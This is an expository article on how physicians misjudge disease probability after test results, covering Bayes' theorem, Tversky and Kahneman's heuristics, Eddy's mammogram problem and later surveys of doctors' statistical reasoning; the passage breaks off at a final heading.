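# Heuristics and biases in physicians' judgements of disease probability

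## Background: what a test result should tell a doctor, and the three heuristics

Psychologists and physicians who study heuristics and biases in medicine want to know how doctors judge the probability that a patient has a disease, and why they sometimes judge it badly. The subject took its present form from a 1974 paper in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge probabilities with three mental shortcuts, or heuristics: representativeness, availability and anchoring. In 1982 the physician David Eddy published a chapter on mammograms that became the best-known evidence that doctors misread test results, and medical writers used the heuristics to explain such errors. Critics have offered other explanations, and some think the errors come largely from how experimenters pose the question.

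Choosing between these views first requires some arithmetic, because nobody can call a doctor's estimate wrong without knowing the correct one.

### The right answer

The *prevalence* (or *base rate*) of a disease is the share of a population that has it. The *pretest probability* is the probability, before the test result is known, that a particular patient has the disease. For someone picked at random from the population, it equals the prevalence. For a patient with suggestive symptoms, it is higher than the prevalence in the general population, and the doctor has to estimate how much higher. The *posttest probability* is the probability that the patient has the disease given the test result.

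A test's *sensitivity* is the probability of a positive result in someone who has the disease, and its *specificity* is the probability of a negative result in someone who does not. The *false-positive rate* is the probability of a positive result in someone without the disease, which equals 1 minus the specificity. Researchers measure these by testing people whose condition they have established in some other way. A doctor knows the result but not the condition, and so after a positive result needs the *positive predictive value*, the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease. This depends on the prevalence as well as on the test, but many people assume that it must be high, as Brose, Binder and colleagues (2023) remark in *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*.

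Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability theory for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how. With D for disease, T+ for a positive result and a vertical bar for "given":

P(D | T+) = P(T+ | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(T+ | D) × P(D) + P(T+ | not D) × P(not D)]

The positive predictive value is the proportion of people who both have the disease and test positive, divided by the proportion who test positive. The first proportion is sensitivity times prevalence. The second is that product plus the false-positive rate times the proportion of people without the disease. For a single patient, the pretest probability replaces the prevalence, and the result is that patient's posttest probability.

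In an invented example, an infection has a prevalence of 5 per cent, and a blood test for it has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 85 per cent. Of 2,000 people, 100 have the infection, and the test detects 90 of them. It also gives a positive result for 15 per cent of the 1,900 people without the infection, or 285.

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 285 | 375 |
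| Negative result | 10 | 1,615 | 1,625 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Of the 375 people who test positive, 90 have the infection, so the positive predictive value is 24 per cent. The test detects nine in ten infections, but about three in four positive results are false because uninfected people outnumber infected people by 19 to 1. After a negative result, the probability of infection falls to 10 in 1,625, or 0.6 per cent.

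The same theorem has an odds form, which is easier to use at a bedside. Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not, so a probability of 5 per cent corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The *likelihood ratio* is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease:

posttest odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6. Odds of 1 to 19 become 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6 ÷ (6 + 19), again 24 per cent. For a negative result, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.10 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.12.

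Now suppose that another patient's symptoms have already put the pretest probability at 40 per cent, which is odds of 2 to 3. A positive result on the same test turns these into 12 to 3, a posttest probability of 80 per cent. The laboratory report would look identical for both patients. (The comparison supposes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in people with symptoms as in people without, which is not true of every real test.)

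The invented figures do not make the test look unrealistically poor. In an example that Brose and colleagues built from the medical literature, 50 of 1,000 patients have thyroid cancer. An ultrasound scan looks suspicious in 20 of those 50 and in 110 of the 950 without cancer. So of the 130 patients with a suspicious scan, 20 have cancer, or about 15 per cent.

### The claim of 1974

Few people work through such sums in their heads. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that people instead rely on a few heuristics, which reduce a difficult task, such as assessing a probability, to a simpler judgement. They compared this with judging distance by eye, where an object seems nearer the more sharply it appears. The rule has some validity, since more distant objects in any one scene look more blurred, but anyone who relies on it will overestimate distances in haze and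 underestimate them on a clear day.

A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one, and a *bias* is a systematic error, in a predictable direction, that a heuristic produces. "Bias" here does not mean prejudice or wishful thinking. Tversky and Kahneman set such motives aside, and pointed out that several of the errors persisted when experimenters rewarded people for correct answers. They also thought that the heuristics usually work, which is easy to forget because most of the literature is about mistakes.

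*Representativeness* means judging the probability that a case belongs to a class by how closely the case resembles the class. A doctor using this heuristic may think of Cushing's disease, a rare hormonal disorder, when a patient has obesity, high blood pressure and glucose intolerance, although most such patients do not have it (Dawson, 1995, *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*). The resemblance does not depend on how common the disease is, so the heuristic should lead to *base-rate neglect*, which means giving prevalence too little weight or none.

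*Availability* means judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example that someone may assess the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling heart attacks among acquaintances. The method works because common things are generally easier to recall, but recent and vivid events are also easy to recall, even when they are rare.

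*Anchoring* means starting from an initial value and adjusting too little, so people who start from different values end with different estimates. In medicine, the word also refers more loosely to sticking to a first diagnosis, which need not involve a number.

Anchoring differs from the other two heuristics. The 1974 paper contained no general definition of a heuristic, as Kahneman (2018) acknowledged in the published text of his 2002 Nobel lecture. By then he and the psychologist Shane Frederick had supplied one, in which a person who has to judge one attribute of a thing substitutes another that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone asked what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect judge how easy it is to think of quick break-ups. Representativeness and availability fit this definition, but Kahneman excluded anchoring because the person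 is still judging the original quantity, and a particular value of it has merely become more prominent. The popular summary of the theory, that people answer an easier question than the one they face, is therefore accurate only for representativeness and availability.

### How an error becomes evidence

Heuristics can't be observed directly, so Tversky and Kahneman inferred them from the mistakes each should cause, much as vision researchers learn about normal sight from optical illusions. They sometimes checked answers against a plain fact, such as which of two groups of names in a list was larger, but for probabilities they more often used a rule. The rule for how far evidence should change an opinion was Bayes' theorem. The pattern in how people's answers differ from the theorem's suggests which heuristic they used.

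The invented infection can show how an experimenter infers a heuristic from doctors' answers. One group is given a pretest probability of 5 per cent and another group 40 per cent, so the correct answers are 24 and 80 per cent. If both groups give much the same answer, they have ignored the base rate, as people judging by resemblance would. If estimates rise among doctors who have just treated a case of the infection, and nothing else about the patients has changed, availability is the likely explanation. Anchoring would make answers shift with an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand.

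A single wrong answer reveals much less about how a doctor reached it. Suppose a doctor puts the probability of infection after a positive test at 85 per cent when the right figure is 24 per cent. The doctor may have thought that a positive result is just what an infected patient would show, which is representativeness. Or the doctor may have started from the sensitivity of 90 per cent and adjusted down too little, which is anchoring. Or the doctor may have misread what the 90 per cent referred to and lowered the figure slightly out of caution, which need not involve a heuristic. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, gave a sensible test for such cases. They held that a heuristic is most useful as an explanation when it accounts for errors that break different rules across a variety of problems. A stricter check is to measure the supposed substitute directly,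 by having one group rate resemblance and another rate probability and seeing whether the ratings agree.

They also separated people who do not accept a rule from people who accept it but fail to apply it. One of the two liked to ask squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. Most said it made no difference. When told that a fluke result is less likely in a longer game, nearly all of them agreed at once that they had been wrong. They had understood the principle but had not seen that it applied. Similarly, a doctor who knows Bayes' theorem but does not think of it may need only a reminder, while one who finds it implausible needs teaching.

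The method rests on two assumptions. One is that Bayes' theorem is the right standard. This became the normal working premise in medical research. Elstein (1999), in *Heuristics and biases*, describes diagnosis as the revision of opinion on imperfect information, with the theorem as the formal rule for it. The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that the theorem settles the answer to a given question. Tversky and Kahneman saw part of the difficulty. They argued that a person's probabilities must fit the rest of what that person believes. One view, which treats probability as a person's degree of belief, accepts any internally consistent set of beliefs, and they found this too lenient. A gambler's beliefs about the next toss could be consistent with one another and still conflict with the gambler's own belief that coins have no memory. They conceded, though, that no simple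 formal procedure can check whether probabilities fit a person's other beliefs.

A problem like the invented infection supplies every number, but the answer of 24 per cent follows only if the doctor accepts them all. A doctor who suspects that people who get this test are sicker than the general population has a higher pretest probability in mind, and for that doctor 24 per cent is too low.

The other assumption is that people understand the question as the experimenter meant it. Kahneman and Tversky granted that an answer may contradict a rule of statistics simply because the subject misunderstood the question or the investigator misunderstood the answer. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect a speaker to be informative and relevant. A participant given useless information will therefore look for a use for it, perhaps reasonably. In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman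 argued more firmly that educated people can hardly have a concept of probability that coincides with similarity, and that they know what they were asked but fail to notice that they have answered a different question. This is a good reply where the wording is plain, but it has less force for test results. "The probability of a positive result if the patient has the disease" and "the probability of the disease if the patient has a positive result" contain nearly the same words, so a hurried reader can confuse them without using a heuristic.

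### From students to surgeons

Very little of the original evidence concerned doctors. The subjects Tversky and Kahneman described were mainly undergraduates and other people without special training, along with some high school students and a number of research psychologists. Applying the results to medicine meant extending them, and the 1974 paper gave some reason to do so. People with extensive training in statistics avoided the elementary errors but made similar ones in subtler problems. Experience did not seem to help much either, because hardly anyone groups their predictions by stated probability and counts how many come true. Without such a count, people would not discover that only half of the things they call 90 per cent likely happen.

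Doctors are in some ways worse placed than most people to keep such a tally. Dawson notes that ethical concerns and cost often stop clinicians from ordering the definitive test that would show whether an estimate was right. But doctors judge real patients in a field they know well, while the students answered written puzzles about strangers.

In 1978, Detmer, Fryback and Gassner made an early attempt to find the heuristics among doctors. According to Dawson, they asked surgeons to estimate the death rate for the entire surgical service. Surgeons from specialties with high mortality (cardiovascular surgery, neurosurgery and general surgery) gave estimates more than double those of their colleagues in plastic surgery, orthopaedics and urology. Both groups were estimating the same number, so at least one of them was badly wrong. Dawson attributes the gap to availability, since a surgeon's own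 cases come to mind more easily than other people's. That is plausible, but heart surgeons also see a more lethal sample of operations than plastic surgeons do, and a heart surgeon who generalised carefully from that sample would also guess high. Most of the surgeons also put the death rate among their own patients below the rate for the whole service, which availability does not explain. Dawson classes this as a self-serving bias, separate from the heuristics. The study also asked surgeons to estimate how often patients die, which is a different task from working out what a test result means.

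Medical writers took up the theory with varying degrees of confidence. Dawson wrote in 1995 that the frequency and size of the effects in medicine were still largely unknown. Four years later, Elstein stated without qualification that heuristics and biases are the cognitive factors behind some well-documented errors in clinical reasoning. In *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (2002), Elstein and Schwarz described research on decision making as one of two particularly influential approaches to diagnostic error, along with research on how doctors solve problems. Crowley and colleagues noted in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* (2012) that many authors link heuristics to medical error, while others regard the same shortcuts as fast, effective and potentially very accurate in the clinic.

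Eddy's chapter on how physicians interpret a mammogram did more than any other example to connect the theory to medicine. It appeared in 1982 in a volume that Kahneman edited with Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic, which opens with a reprint of Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper.

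## Eddy's mammogram problem

David Eddy came from a family of physicians and trained to be a surgeon. In 1972, aged 31 and halfway through a residency in cardiovascular surgery at Stanford University, he decided to leave. According to *Catalyst*, Southwick's profile of him, he found surgery too imperfect an art, with too many arbitrary judgements and too few hard facts. He took a doctorate in engineering instead, and in 1976 he published a mathematical model for analysing cancer screening programmes.

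Eddy began working on mammography in the autumn of 1974, when he had to give a talk on how physicians make decisions and chose diagnostic mammography as the example. Eddy (2011) recalls in *The Origins of Evidence-Based Medicine* that Betty Ford, the wife of the American president, and Happy Rockefeller, whose husband was about to become vice-president, had just learned that they had breast cancer. Tversky and Kahneman published their paper on heuristics that year, but Eddy was working on a medical decision and had no psychological theory to test.

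In Eddy's problem, a doctor must decide whether a woman with a breast mass, which could be cancer, needs a biopsy. In a biopsy, a doctor removes tissue for a pathologist to examine. This usually establishes whether the mass is cancer, but many of the women who have one turn out to have a harmless lump. A mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is easier on the patient but less conclusive. It only changes the probability of cancer, and the doctor must then judge whether that probability is high enough to justify a biopsy. That judgement also depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to operate needlessly. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, acknowledged such questions of value but discussed only the probabilities, specifically how physicians interpret a mammogram result.

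### The calculation

Galloway (2011), in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, sets out the numbers. Before the mammogram, the woman has a 1 per cent probability of breast cancer. Mammography has a sensitivity of 79.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.4 per cent, so its false-positive rate is 9.6 per cent. The mammogram comes back positive. The probability that she has cancer follows from Bayes' theorem in four lines:

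P(cancer and positive) = 0.792 × 0.01 = 0.00792

P(no cancer and positive) = 0.096 × 0.99 = 0.09504

P(positive) = 0.00792 + 0.09504 = 0.10296

P(cancer | positive) = 0.00792 ÷ 0.10296 = 0.077, or 7.7 per cent

The odds form gives the same answer with less arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of a positive mammogram is 0.792 ÷ 0.096 = 8.25. Odds of 1 to 99 become 8.25 to 99, which is 1 to 12, so the woman has one chance in 13 of having cancer. The positive result raises the odds more than eightfold, but they were so low to begin with that cancer remains improbable. A negative mammogram would have lowered the probability to 0.00208 ÷ (0.00208 + 0.89496), or 0.23 per cent, about 1 in 430.

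Many later versions of the problem give the answer as 7.8 per cent because they use a sensitivity rounded to 80 per cent, which changes the last line of the calculation to 0.008 ÷ 0.10304.

Eddy's answer would be low even with a more accurate test. According to the National Academies' *Saving Women's Lives* (2005), estimates of screening mammography's sensitivity range from 83 to 95 per cent, and its specificity is generally between 90 and 98 per cent. Eddy's sensitivity is a little below that range, and his specificity is near the bottom of it. With the highest figure from each range and the same 1 per cent starting point, the probability of cancer after a positive result would be 32 per cent. That is four times Eddy's answer, but most women with a positive mammogram would still not have cancer.

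### What the physicians answered

Eddy put the problem to about 100 physicians, and about 95 of them estimated the probability of cancer at around 75 per cent, almost ten times the correct figure. Galloway and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer both report these figures. Gigerenzer came across the result as a young researcher and later made a career of studying the problem (Gigerenzer, in *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*).

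According to Galloway, Eddy described the group of physicians as informal, and Gigerenzer contrasts Eddy's "informal study" with the systematic experiments that followed. Neither Galloway nor Gigerenzer gives the doctors' specialties, how Eddy found them, whether they had pencil and paper, or how far individual answers were from 75. Both numbers in the result are approximate.

A sample like this can establish that physicians make this mistake, and that it is not confined to a few who are bad with numbers. Even if Eddy had asked an unusually weak group, and only half of all physicians made the same error, the result would still be alarming. But the sample cannot establish that 95 per cent of physicians get the problem wrong, although people often quote the result that way. If Eddy had drawn the 100 at random from all American physicians, the margin of error would have been about five percentage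 points either way. Nobody knows how he chose them, so no margin of error can be calculated.

The agreement among the answers is also suspicious. When Galloway gave British pathologists a problem with almost the same numbers, the consultants' answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and other surveys of doctors have also found a wide scatter. Eddy's physicians may really have agreed with one another, but "around 75 per cent" seems more likely to be a rounded summary of more varied answers. If so, the exact figure is weak evidence.

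Eddy concluded that physicians "do not manage uncertainty very well" and that their errors in probabilistic reasoning threaten the quality of medical care. Kuipers, Moskowitz and Kassirer (1988), who studied how expert physicians think through a risky decision, cited Eddy's chapter as evidence that doctors who use numerical probabilities make errors serious enough to cause bad practice. But they also observed that physicians rarely reason with mathematical probabilities in everyday work. If so, Eddy asked doctors for a kind of estimate they seldom make, and those who answered badly may not make bad decisions about biopsies.

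The difference between 7.7 and 75 per cent may not change the decision to biopsy. A doctor who thinks any lump with more than a 5 per cent chance of malignancy needs a biopsy will order one in either case. The inflated figure causes harm if the doctor would otherwise have waited or tried another test first, or if the doctor passes it on to the patient. A woman who is told that she probably has cancer, when the chance is 1 in 13, has been badly misinformed even if the biopsy was the right choice.

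### Errors in print

Eddy also reviewed what physicians had published about mammography and found mistakes of reasoning there too. People quote this evidence much less often than his survey, but it is stronger in one way. A physician writing a journal article chooses the words, has time to check them and has an editor, whereas someone answering an informal question may be hurried or misread it, and critics can blame the question's wording.

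Dawson describes one of Eddy's examples, a surgical article whose author explained that a positive mammogram can make breast cancer more likely but did not consider that a negative one makes it less likely. With Eddy's figures, this omission matters most for women whose risk of cancer is already substantial. If a doctor puts the probability that a lump is malignant at 20 per cent, a positive mammogram raises it to 67 per cent and a negative one lowers it to about 5 per cent. A surgeon who considers only positive results will treat a woman with a negative mammogram as though her risk were still 20 per cent.

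Eddy explained the underlying problem by distinguishing *retrospective* from *predictive* accuracy. Retrospective accuracy consists of a test's sensitivity and specificity, which are measured in patients whose condition is already established. Predictive accuracy is the probability that a given test result correctly indicates a patient's condition. In the mammogram problem, the sensitivity is 79.2 per cent and the specificity is 90.4 per cent. The predictive accuracy of a positive result is only 7.7 per cent, while a woman with a negative mammogram has a 99.8 per cent probability of being free of cancer.

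Ordinary medical prose makes the two easy to mix up, because "accuracy" can refer to either. It can also refer to the share of all women whom the test classifies correctly, which in this problem is 90.3 per cent. A reader who learns that mammography is "90 per cent accurate" may well suppose that a woman with a positive result has a 90 per cent chance of cancer. (By that overall measure, a doctor who told every woman that she was healthy, without an X-ray, would be 99 per cent accurate.)

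The mix-up is just as tempting with negative results. About one in five women with breast cancer has a negative mammogram, since the sensitivity is 79.2 per cent. But a woman whose chance of cancer was 1 per cent before the test has a 1 in 430 chance after a negative result. A doctor who confused the two figures would put her chance at one in five and think it reckless to delay a biopsy. That doctor would send women for biopsy whatever the mammogram showed, so there would be no point in ordering one.

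Because Eddy was looking for mistakes, the published errors he collected do not show how many other authors got the point right. The survey does not have this weakness. Still, the passages make it hard to dismiss the physicians' answers as a product of the way Eddy asked his question, because doctors made related errors in their own published writing.

Gigerenzer reports that Eddy's remedy was to teach Bayes's rule, but has little faith in it himself. He says that few medical schools teach the rule and that most students who learn it forget it within a few weeks of the exam. He prefers to present the numbers as counts of people instead of percentages. Teaching would also do little for doctors who already know the rule but don't think to use it.

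Eddy's later career suggests another remedy, which requires less of individual doctors. In 1980 he wrote recommendations on cancer screening for the American Cancer Society, and he spent much of the next two decades persuading medical organisations to base their guidelines on explicit evidence and numerical estimates of outcomes. If a guideline already includes the calculation, a physician who would get it wrong does not need to attempt it. This works best for standard situations such as screening. The pretest probability for a particular woman with a particular lump is harder to specify in advance.

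### Where representativeness came in

The book gives little support for reading Eddy's chapter as a demonstration of representativeness in medicine, though its subtitle, *Heuristics and Biases*, could easily suggest that. Tversky, Kahneman and their co-editor Slovic placed the chapter in a part on how people judge whether two things go together, not in the parts on representativeness and availability. The index lists Eddy's pages under Bayes' theorem, mammography, predictive and retrospective accuracy, and the value of diagnostic information, but not under representativeness, availability, anchoring or the neglect of base rates. An index can miss a passing remark, so Eddy may still have used these words, but an indexer would hardly have overlooked an explanation of the physicians' errors by one of the book's central ideas. In his abstract, Eddy mentions major errors in probabilistic reasoning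 but no heuristic.

Later writers gave the result different psychological labels. Galloway classes it as base-rate error, the error that representativeness should produce, because the doctors gave too little weight to the base rate of 1 per cent. *The inverse fallacy and quantum formalism* (2007) presents it as a case of the *inverse fallacy*, in which a person takes the probability of a positive result given disease for the probability of disease given a positive result. On this reading, the important fact is that the doctors' estimate of 75 per cent is close to the test's sensitivity of 79.2 per cent. Dawson discussed representativeness in medicine but cited Eddy under a different heading, the tendency to look only for evidence that confirms a suspicion. Thirteen years after Eddy's chapter, Dawson wrote that investigators still needed to obtain empirical evidence about the effects of representativeness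 in medical decisions.

The survey could not have shown which of these labels is correct, because the problem that Galloway and Gigerenzer describe has only one pretest probability, 1 per cent, and neither of them mentions a separate measure of resemblance. The figure of 75 per cent favours the inverse fallacy, but only slightly, given how loosely the answers are reported. A doctor who ignored the 1 per cent, treated cancer and its absence as equally likely and then applied Bayes' theorem correctly would have arrived at 89 per cent.

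### From a breast mass to routine screening

Mandel (2014) points out that most psychological research on Bayesian reasoning since the 1970s has used tasks of the same form, and gives Eddy's problem as an example. The subject is given a base rate and one or two facts about a test, and must work out a posttest probability. The woman in Eddy's problem had a breast mass, which later accounts leave out. Gigerenzer describes Eddy's question as one about a "positive screening mammogram". In *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (2018) and *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021), which both adapt the problem from Eddy, the woman belongs to a particular age group and takes part in routine screening. The "mammography problem" in *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* (2020) has new numbers as well.

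| Version | The woman | Probability before the mammogram | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy | Has a breast mass | 1% | 79.2% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Gigerenzer | Attends screening | 1% | 80% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* | Attends screening | 1% | 80% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| *A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* | Attends screening | 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |

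The calculation is the same for a woman being screened as for a woman with a breast mass, but the change of patient affects how to interpret the doctors' answers. At a screening clinic, 1 per cent is a prevalence, meaning that about one in a hundred women of a certain age without symptoms has cancer. For a woman with a breast mass, 1 per cent is her own pretest probability, and a physician might reasonably think it too low. At one American health maintenance organisation, doctors found cancer in about 6 per cent of the women who came in with a breast symptom over a ten-year period. If the pretest probability is 6 per cent, a positive mammogram raises it to about 35 per cent, using Eddy's figures for the test's accuracy.

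A physician who distrusted the 1 per cent and silently substituted a more familiar number would therefore have had some excuse for a high answer, but not for 75 per cent. That answer would be correct only if the pretest probability were about 27 per cent, so that more than one such lump in four was malignant. It is not credible that nearly all of Eddy's physicians believed this after being told 1 per cent. The screening version is the better experiment because it leaves no such excuse. But the 95 physicians were answering a question from a chapter about breast masses, so their answers do not show how doctors would answer the screening version.

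Gigerenzer argues that even doctors who could not do the calculation should have known the answer, because the medical literature shows that only about one in ten women with a positive screening mammogram has cancer. (Published figures for a first screening mammogram range from 5 to 38 per cent.) This is a fair criticism of a doctor who advises women at screening, but a surgeon deciding whether to biopsy a lump would be wrong to rely on the one-in-ten figure, since it comes mostly from women who have no lump.

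Ignoring the 1 per cent also means something different when the patient has a lump. In the screening version, the doctor overlooks a statistic about other women. In Eddy's problem, the 1 per cent is the physician's estimate, before seeing the X-ray, of the chance that this patient has cancer. A doctor who judges her lump almost certainly harmless and then puts the chance of cancer at 75 per cent because of one positive mammogram has in effect discarded the clinical examination.

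## Surveys that give doctors the numbers

Four years before Eddy's chapter appeared, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, put a shorter question to 20 house officers (doctors still in hospital training), 20 medical students and 20 attending physicians (senior doctors) at four Harvard teaching hospitals. Johnson and Tubau (2015) reproduce the question in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*. It concerns a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Participants had to estimate how likely someone who tested positive was to have the disease, without any information about that patient's symptoms or signs.

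The answer is about 2 per cent. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the other 999 test positive, so at most one in 51 people who test positive has the disease. Only 11 of the 60 participants (18 per cent) gave this answer. The most common answer was 95 per cent, which 27 participants gave.

The question omits the test's sensitivity, so doctors could not calculate an exact answer, but the omission hardly matters. The positive predictive value is at most 1.96 per cent, if the test detects every case, and falls to 1 per cent if it detects only half of them. Suspecting that the people tested were unusually likely to have the disease would not justify an answer of 95 per cent, because about half of them would need to have it.

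The source of the 95 per cent answer is harder to establish. As Johnson and Tubau recount, researchers took such answers as evidence that people neglect base rates. Someone who ignored the prevalence could well have arrived at this figure. If disease and health are equally likely and the test detects every case, the answer is 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95 per cent. But a doctor could also have subtracted 5 from 100, reasoning that a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate must be right 95 per cent of the time. This mistakes the specificity for the positive predictive value. Other doctors may have thought that "false-positive rate" meant the share of positive results that are false, which would make 95 per cent the correct answer.

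### What doctors mean by "false-positive rate"

Many doctors of the time did understand the term that way. Berwick, Fineberg and Weinstein (1981), in *When Doctors Meet Numbers*, gave a multiple-choice test of statistical skills to 281 doctors and medical students, mainly in the Boston area. One item showed a two-by-two table of disease against test result and asked which fraction was the false-positive rate. These were the three main answers:

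| False positives as a share of | Medical students | House officers | Practising physicians | Academic physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without the disease | 69% | 16% | 15% | 29% |
| All positive results | 0% | 60% | 26% | 49% |
| Everyone tested | 0% | 24% | 41% | 16% |

Berwick and colleagues counted the first definition as correct but acknowledged that some authorities preferred the second. On the Harvard question, the third definition also gives the correct answer of about 2 per cent. The second, which three in five of these house officers chose, makes 95 per cent the right answer. Some of the 27 people who answered 95 per cent at Harvard may therefore have misunderstood the term rather than reasoned badly. Technical terms may still cause trouble; a survey in Istanbul, *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, gives them as a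 possible reason for poor answers to a hypothetical question.

Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the Boston test also included a version of the Harvard question that avoided the term. In this version, 1,000 people in a city of 1 million have "Disease K", and everyone in the city takes a test for it. The test is positive in 95 per cent of people with the disease and negative in 95 per cent of people without it. It correctly identifies 950 people and wrongly flags 49,950, so a person with a positive result has a 1.9 per cent chance of having the disease. This version gives the sensitivity, and because everyone is tested, there is no reason to suppose that the people tested are unusually sick.

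Even so, only 32 per cent of the participants chose the correct range, 1 to 3 per cent, from the five options. The figure was 65 per cent among academic physicians but 21 per cent among practising physicians, about what random guessing would produce. But the practising physicians favoured the higher options more than guessers would. Only 24 per cent of them chose either of the two lowest options, compared with the 40 per cent expected from guessing.

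Berwick and colleagues warned against treating the percentage of correct answers as an absolute measure of ability, since whoever writes a test can make it as hard as they like. They had more confidence in comparisons between groups. Practising physicians who had graduated longer ago did worse on the test as a whole, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.53. They may have forgotten what they had learned, or medical schools may have become more selective. Experienced clinicians may also have let these skills lapse because they found they could do good work without them.

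### The repeat and the review

Manrai and colleagues (2014) put the Harvard question to doctors again after 36 years. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, six of 25 attending physicians answered correctly, and other hospital staff, such as interns and residents, did no better. The most common answer was again 95 per cent. The similar result makes it unlikely that the first was a fluke or that later training had solved the problem. But the researchers worked in a single hospital and kept the question's ambiguous term.

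In *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015) searched the literature up to September 2013 and found 24 studies, including those of Casscells, Eddy and Berwick. In 22 of them, health professionals or students had to combine a pretest probability with facts about a test's accuracy. Thirteen studies reported how many participants got the posttest probability right, and the share ranged from 0 to 61 per cent. Most participants overestimated the probability of disease after a positive result. Only two studies found some evidence of successful Bayesian reasoning.

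The range is too wide for a single percentage to describe how well doctors do this. The studies differed in their questions, their participants and how they presented the figures, and Whiting and colleagues judged them too varied to average. The share of participants who did not answer ranged from almost none to 40 per cent. The reviewers did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, because no accepted tool existed for studies of this kind.

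The review also covered studies of whether health professionals know what the measures mean. Between 76 and 88 per cent could pick the correct definition of sensitivity from a list, but producing a definition unaided was much harder. In one study, 13 of 50 general practitioners said that they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but in interviews only one of the 13 could define any of them. A doctor who recognises a term but cannot say which group of patients it describes could easily use a correct figure in the wrong part of a calculation.

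Participants also misjudged negative results, though fewer studies tested this. In one study, 56 per cent of participants thought disease was more probable after a negative result than before it. This is a stranger mistake than misjudging the size of the change, because a negative result should make disease less probable.

### Eight problems and a confidence rating

All of these studies scored answers as right or wrong, so a doctor who guessed an answer scored the same as one who was sure of it. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, tried to distinguish guesses from confident answers. Thirty physicians from two hospitals in Germany and 56 psychology and medical students each worked through eight online problems on conditions such as prostate cancer, malaria, HIV and Covid-19. Each problem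 gave the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as percentages and asked for the probability of disease after a positive result. Participants supplied their own figure in the first four problems and chose from four options in the last four.

Participants rated their certainty in each answer from 0 to 4 (complete certainty). They gained that many points if the answer was correct and lost that many if it was wrong. The overall score was the average over the eight problems. The table also gives each group's average error rate over the problems.

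| Group | Number | Wrong answers | Mean score | Participants with a score below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56 | 83% | −0.83 | 73% |
| All physicians | 30 | 77% | −0.55 | 70% |
| Residents | 11 | 87% | −1.24 | 100% |
| Specialists and senior physicians | 19 | 71% | −0.15 | 53% |

The physicians did not score significantly higher than the students, but the two groups may still have differed, because Hefter and colleagues had planned a study large enough to detect only a fairly big difference. Many of the students were also studying psychology and so had regular training in statistics, which made them harder to outscore than members of the public. Still, medical knowledge helped the physicians little. On the prostate cancer problem, 80 per cent of each group were wrong, although 11 of the 30 physicians were urologists.

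The specialists and senior physicians scored significantly higher than the residents. Experience may have taught them how much prevalence matters, or hospitals may promote people who were better at such reasoning to begin with. There is a little evidence against the second explanation, because residents and specialists had identical average scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Across all 86 participants, people who did better on the puzzles did somewhat better on the medical problems, but the correlation was only 0.21.

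The difference between the residents and the specialists is very uncertain because there were only 11 residents and 19 specialists. The estimated effect was large, at 0.79 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.55. The specialists still did badly, getting slightly more than two of the eight problems right on average, while the residents got one.

Hefter and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of misconceptions, meaning false beliefs held with confidence. The averages support a weaker claim, that some physicians were no doubt confidently wrong but many of the wrong answers must have come with real doubt. If the physicians were completely certain of every correct answer, their mean score implies an average certainty of about 1.9 out of 4 when they were wrong, just below the middle of the scale. If they were less than certain of their correct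 answers, the figure is lower still.

*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger survey, which asked 898 French-speaking doctors and medical students about vaccine efficacy, p-values and test results. Accuracy was low and the participants were overconfident on the whole, but they too were generally less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. This matters for patients because a doctor who feels unsure can look up the answer or ask a colleague.

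### Surgeons choosing between statements

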